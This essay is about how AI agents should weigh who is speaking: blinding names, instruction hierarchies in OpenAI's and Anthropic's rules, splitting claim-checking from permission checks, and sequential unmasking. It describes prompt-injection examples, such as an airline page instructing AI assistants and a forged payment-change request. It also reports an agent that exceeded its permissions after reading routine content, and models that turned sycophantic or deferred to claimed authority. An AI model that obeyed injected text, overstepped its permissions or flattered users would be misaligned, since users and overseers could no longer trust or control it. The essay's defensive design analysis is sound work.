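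Blinding can make planted evidence harder to detect. Suppose an agent reads three memos that support the same claim. If three people wrote them independently and each is right 75% of the time, the memos multiply the odds of the claim by 27. If one person wrote all three, they may multiply the odds by only 3, the same as a single memo. An agent can't tell these cases apart if software has deleted the names. Replacing each name with a consistent pseudonym, such as "Sender A", would hide the writers' rank but still show whether the memos had a common source.

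An agent can also exceed its permissions when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent at a university lab that did so after reading routine content. It had been instructed to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to be resourceful before asking, and no software enforced which instruction took priority. Hiding names would not have resolved the conflict between those instructions.

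### Whose instructions count

An agent has to know whose instructions to follow. Hiding who is in charge may also make agents less careful. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) compared teams of agents with a visible leader, a hidden leader or no leader, and concluded that hidden leaders suppressed the agents' protective behaviour.

AI companies deal with this by ranking the sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out this order, from highest to lowest:

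| Level | Source |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI's other rules, which it can change through system messages |
| Developer | The business or programmer building on the model |
| User | The person using the product |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec that context can override |
| No authority | Retrieved pages, other tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages |

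Mowshowitz, who compared this edition with the one from October 2026, found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

To apply the order, the model first collects every instruction that might be relevant and gives each the authority of the message it came in. It then discards any that conflict with a higher level or that a later message at the same level has replaced. Suppose a travel company tells its agent to book only refundable fares, and a customer asks for the cheapest flight. The agent should look for the cheapest refundable fare. If an airline's web page contains an instruction for AI assistants to choose its premium cabin, the agent should ignore it but can still use the page's prices. A customer could give the page some authority by telling the agent to follow the airline's instructions for checking in.

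A claim typed into a message doesn't change the message's role, but the role identifies the channel the message came through, not who wrote it. OpenAI describes the user role as a catch-all that can also contain data for the model, and notes that the model can't tell whether an application has an end user separate from its developer. An agent that handles payments therefore needs a login or something similar to establish which user is asking.

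A model has to learn to respect roles because it reads them in the same sequence of text as everything else. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model so that, when a lower-level instruction conflicted with a higher-level one, it responded as if it had never seen the lower-level one. This is similar to consistency training, except that the model learns to ignore an unauthorised instruction instead of a misleading cue.

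Such training does not always work. Yilin Geng and colleagues, in *Control Illusion* (2026), found that models did not reliably put system instructions above user instructions, even in simple conflicts over formatting. Appeals to authority, expertise or consensus in the text influenced the models more than the roles did. This is a good reason to remove claims of rank from messages while keeping verified roles. Newer models may do better. OpenAI reports that its models have improved at respecting the chain of command, and that overall compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% in GPT-4o to 87% in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

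### What the companies' rules say about identity

OpenAI and Anthropic both let identity determine whom a model obeys. Under OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both (summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI argues that it would be deciding moral questions for everyone if it instead trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society.

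Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. According to *Understanding Principals*, a chapter in an online copy, Anthropic has the most authority of Claude's three kinds of principal, and only decisions it reaches through official processes count as its own. A genuine Anthropic employee acting alone would therefore not have the company's full authority. The constitution does not rank the three kinds of principal strictly, because users keep some protections that operators (the businesses that build on Claude) can't remove.

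Anthropic handles unverified claims much as OpenAI does. It asks Claude to be wary of giving more than a user's trust to text in a user's message that supposedly comes from an operator or Anthropic. Claude can be less wary of instructions to be more careful, since it would usually follow those from a user anyway. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lists claims of authority among the questions any such document has to address.

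Another problem arises when one agent tells another that a manager has approved an action. Under the constitution, if the agent passing this on could not have given the approval itself, Claude should treat the message as a report of an approval, not as the approval. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's revision addresses a related loophole by adding that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task. The revision also lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main kinds of risk.

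OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to give the same facts no matter who is asking. In the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models that when a user asks an objective question, the factual parts of the answer should not change with the phrasing. The model may acknowledge the user's opinion but should not change its own position just to agree. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to say plainly what is true when the evidence is clear, even if some people don't want to hear it.

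OpenAI's new guidance on memory applies a similar standard to personalisation. KIberblick reports that, under the guidance, users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. The model should distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, and an inferred preference should never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet these aims. For example, Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made several models, including one of OpenAI's, more sycophantic.

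### When identity should change the response

The correct answer to some questions depends on facts about the speaker. The right dose of a medicine depends on the patient's age and weight, so a child and an adult who both ask "How much can I take?" need different answers. Giving them different answers doesn't conflict with a rule against tailoring facts to the user, because they are asking about different patients.

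A user's identity can also affect how much information a model should give. A nurse may need details about an overdose that would be dangerous to give someone in distress. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude more latitude on questions about maximum doses if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, though Claude should bear in mind that people sometimes pose as doctors. Under the constitution, Claude should also respond appropriately to signs that a user is a child, but should not assume this from weak evidence. OpenAI has a system level for rules partly so that it can vary them by user characteristics such as age.

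How much proof a model needs should depend on the cost of being wrong. If wrongly accepting a claim is *k* times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the model should accept only when the probability that the claim is true is above

*k* / (*k* + 1)

If giving dangerous information to an impostor is 20 times as bad as withholding it from a real clinician, the model should be more than 95% sure that the user is a clinician before sharing it. But if treating an adult as a child is only a tenth as bad as treating a child as an adult, a 10% chance that the user is a child is enough to treat them as one. So it makes sense to accept an unverified claim that calls for more caution and to doubt one that would remove a safeguard.

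The AI should also be told about a speaker's conflict of interest, and software can do this without revealing the rest of the speaker's identity. If a mattress manufacturer's employee writes a glowing review, the software could replace the writer's name and job title with a note that the writer profits from sales.

People also need to know afterwards who asked an agent to do what. If an agent deletes the wrong customer's records, the company has to find out who gave the order and whether that person had permission. The software running the agent can record this in a log that the model never reads, so the agent doesn't need to see any names while it judges a claim. Similarly, a journal's editor can know who wrote a paper that the reviewers read anonymously.

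### Separating belief from permission

An agent could have one component that judges claims without seeing names and another that checks permission using verified identity. Suppose a message signed by the finance director says that a supplier has changed its bank account and asks the agent to pay an overdue invoice into the new one. The system could handle it in four steps:

1. The mail system establishes which account sent the message and records this outside the text.
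2. Software separates the claims from the request and removes names and titles. The claims are that the invoice is overdue and that the supplier's account has changed.
3. A language model checks the claims against the company's ledger and its correspondence with the supplier.
4. An ordinary program looks up whether the verified sender may order payments of this size. It reads the sender's account and the requested action, but not the message, so no argument in the message can persuade it.

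The agent pays only if the evidence supports the claims and the sender has permission:

| Verified sender | Evidence supports the claims | Evidence doesn't support them |
|---|---|---|
| May order the payment | Pay | Ask the sender and contact the supplier |
| May not order the payment | Pass the request to someone who may | Don't pay, and report the message |

If the sender really is the finance director but has been fooled by a forged letter, the permission check will not catch the mistake. The claim judge might, because it isn't told that a director believes the letter. If an impostor sends a true claim, the claim judge will accept it, but the permission check will stop the payment.

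Suppose the claim judge accepts 10% of false claims, and the permission check passes 1% of unauthorised senders because they have stolen someone's login. If these failures were independent, one fraudulent request in 1,000 would get past both. In practice they are likely to coincide, since someone who has stolen a director's login can also read the director's mail and write a more convincing message. The agent should therefore confirm risky actions through another channel. KIberblick describes a similar example in OpenAI's October 2026 text, in which an agent that normally pays bills without asking checks with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed.

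This design gives up some accuracy, because a verified sender's reliability is useful evidence. The system could keep much of that accuracy by looking up the sender's record and giving the claim judge only the result, for example, that this sender has been right about 19 of 20 account changes. Some statements, such as "I approve this payment," are both a claim about what the speaker wants and an exercise of permission, so they have to go to the permission check with the speaker's identity attached.

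Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues tested a similar division of labour in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model planned an agent's actions from the user's request alone. A second model read untrusted text but could not use any tools, and conventional software checked each action against security rules. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. This is evidence for keeping permission decisions outside the model, though the agent completes somewhat fewer tasks. However, the second model was not blinded to names, so the experiment doesn't show whether blinding the claim judge would add anything.

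### Answering before the name is revealed

A second design hides the speaker's identity only until the model has recorded an answer. Forensic scientists developed a similar procedure, linear sequential unmasking, after finding that information about a suspect could change how examiners interpreted evidence.

In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that Mayfield's own prints had influenced which features the examiners saw in the unclear print from Madrid. To limit this kind of influence, linear sequential unmasking requires examiners to analyse the print from the scene and write down what they see before they look at the suspect's. They can revise their analysis afterwards, but must document the changes. Itiel Dror and colleagues describe the procedure in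 *Context Management Toolbox* (2015).

An AI agent could answer a question three times, first from its own evidence, then after reading the speaker's argument without a name, and finally after learning who the speaker is. The difference between the first two answers would show the effect of the argument, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of the speaker's identity.

In the invoice example, suppose the ledger and correspondence leave the agent 80% sure that the change of bank account is fraudulent. An unnamed colleague's explanation lowers this to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The system then reveals that the colleague is the verified head of accounts, who is right about such changes 95% of the time. That record can shift the odds by a factor of at most 19, enough to make the change about 93% likely to be genuine. If the sender merely claims to be the head of accounts,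 the agent should stay near 60% sure of fraud and ask for confirmation.

The recorded answers also let software detect undue deference. If learning the name made the agent 99% sure that the change was genuine, its odds would have risen by a factor of about 150, nearly eight times the limit. The software could reject the last answer or send the case to a person. This check requires only an estimate of how reliable the speaker usually is, so it works without establishing whether the change was genuine.

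Recording an answer first will not by itself stop a model from deferring. Tang and Lin's models had already answered when the specialist objected, and all five lost accuracy. GPT-4.1 also overruled its blinded copy in some of Christian and Mazor's disputes. The WSDM reviewers who learned authors' names after scoring papers changed few of their scores, but people may feel more committed to a judgement than models do. Some models may instead stick to their earlier answers too firmly. In Ni and Zou's experiment, seeing its earlier answer made Qwen3.5-4B far less likely to give in to a unanimous majority, which would be harmful if the majority were right.

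These experiments tested parts of the sequence, but none recorded a model's answer before the argument, after it, and again after the model learned the speaker's name. A proper trial would include speakers who are right and speakers who are wrong, with both verified and false identities. It would also need to compare the accuracy of the second and third answers. If learning a verified name does not improve accuracy, the system might as well stop before revealing it.
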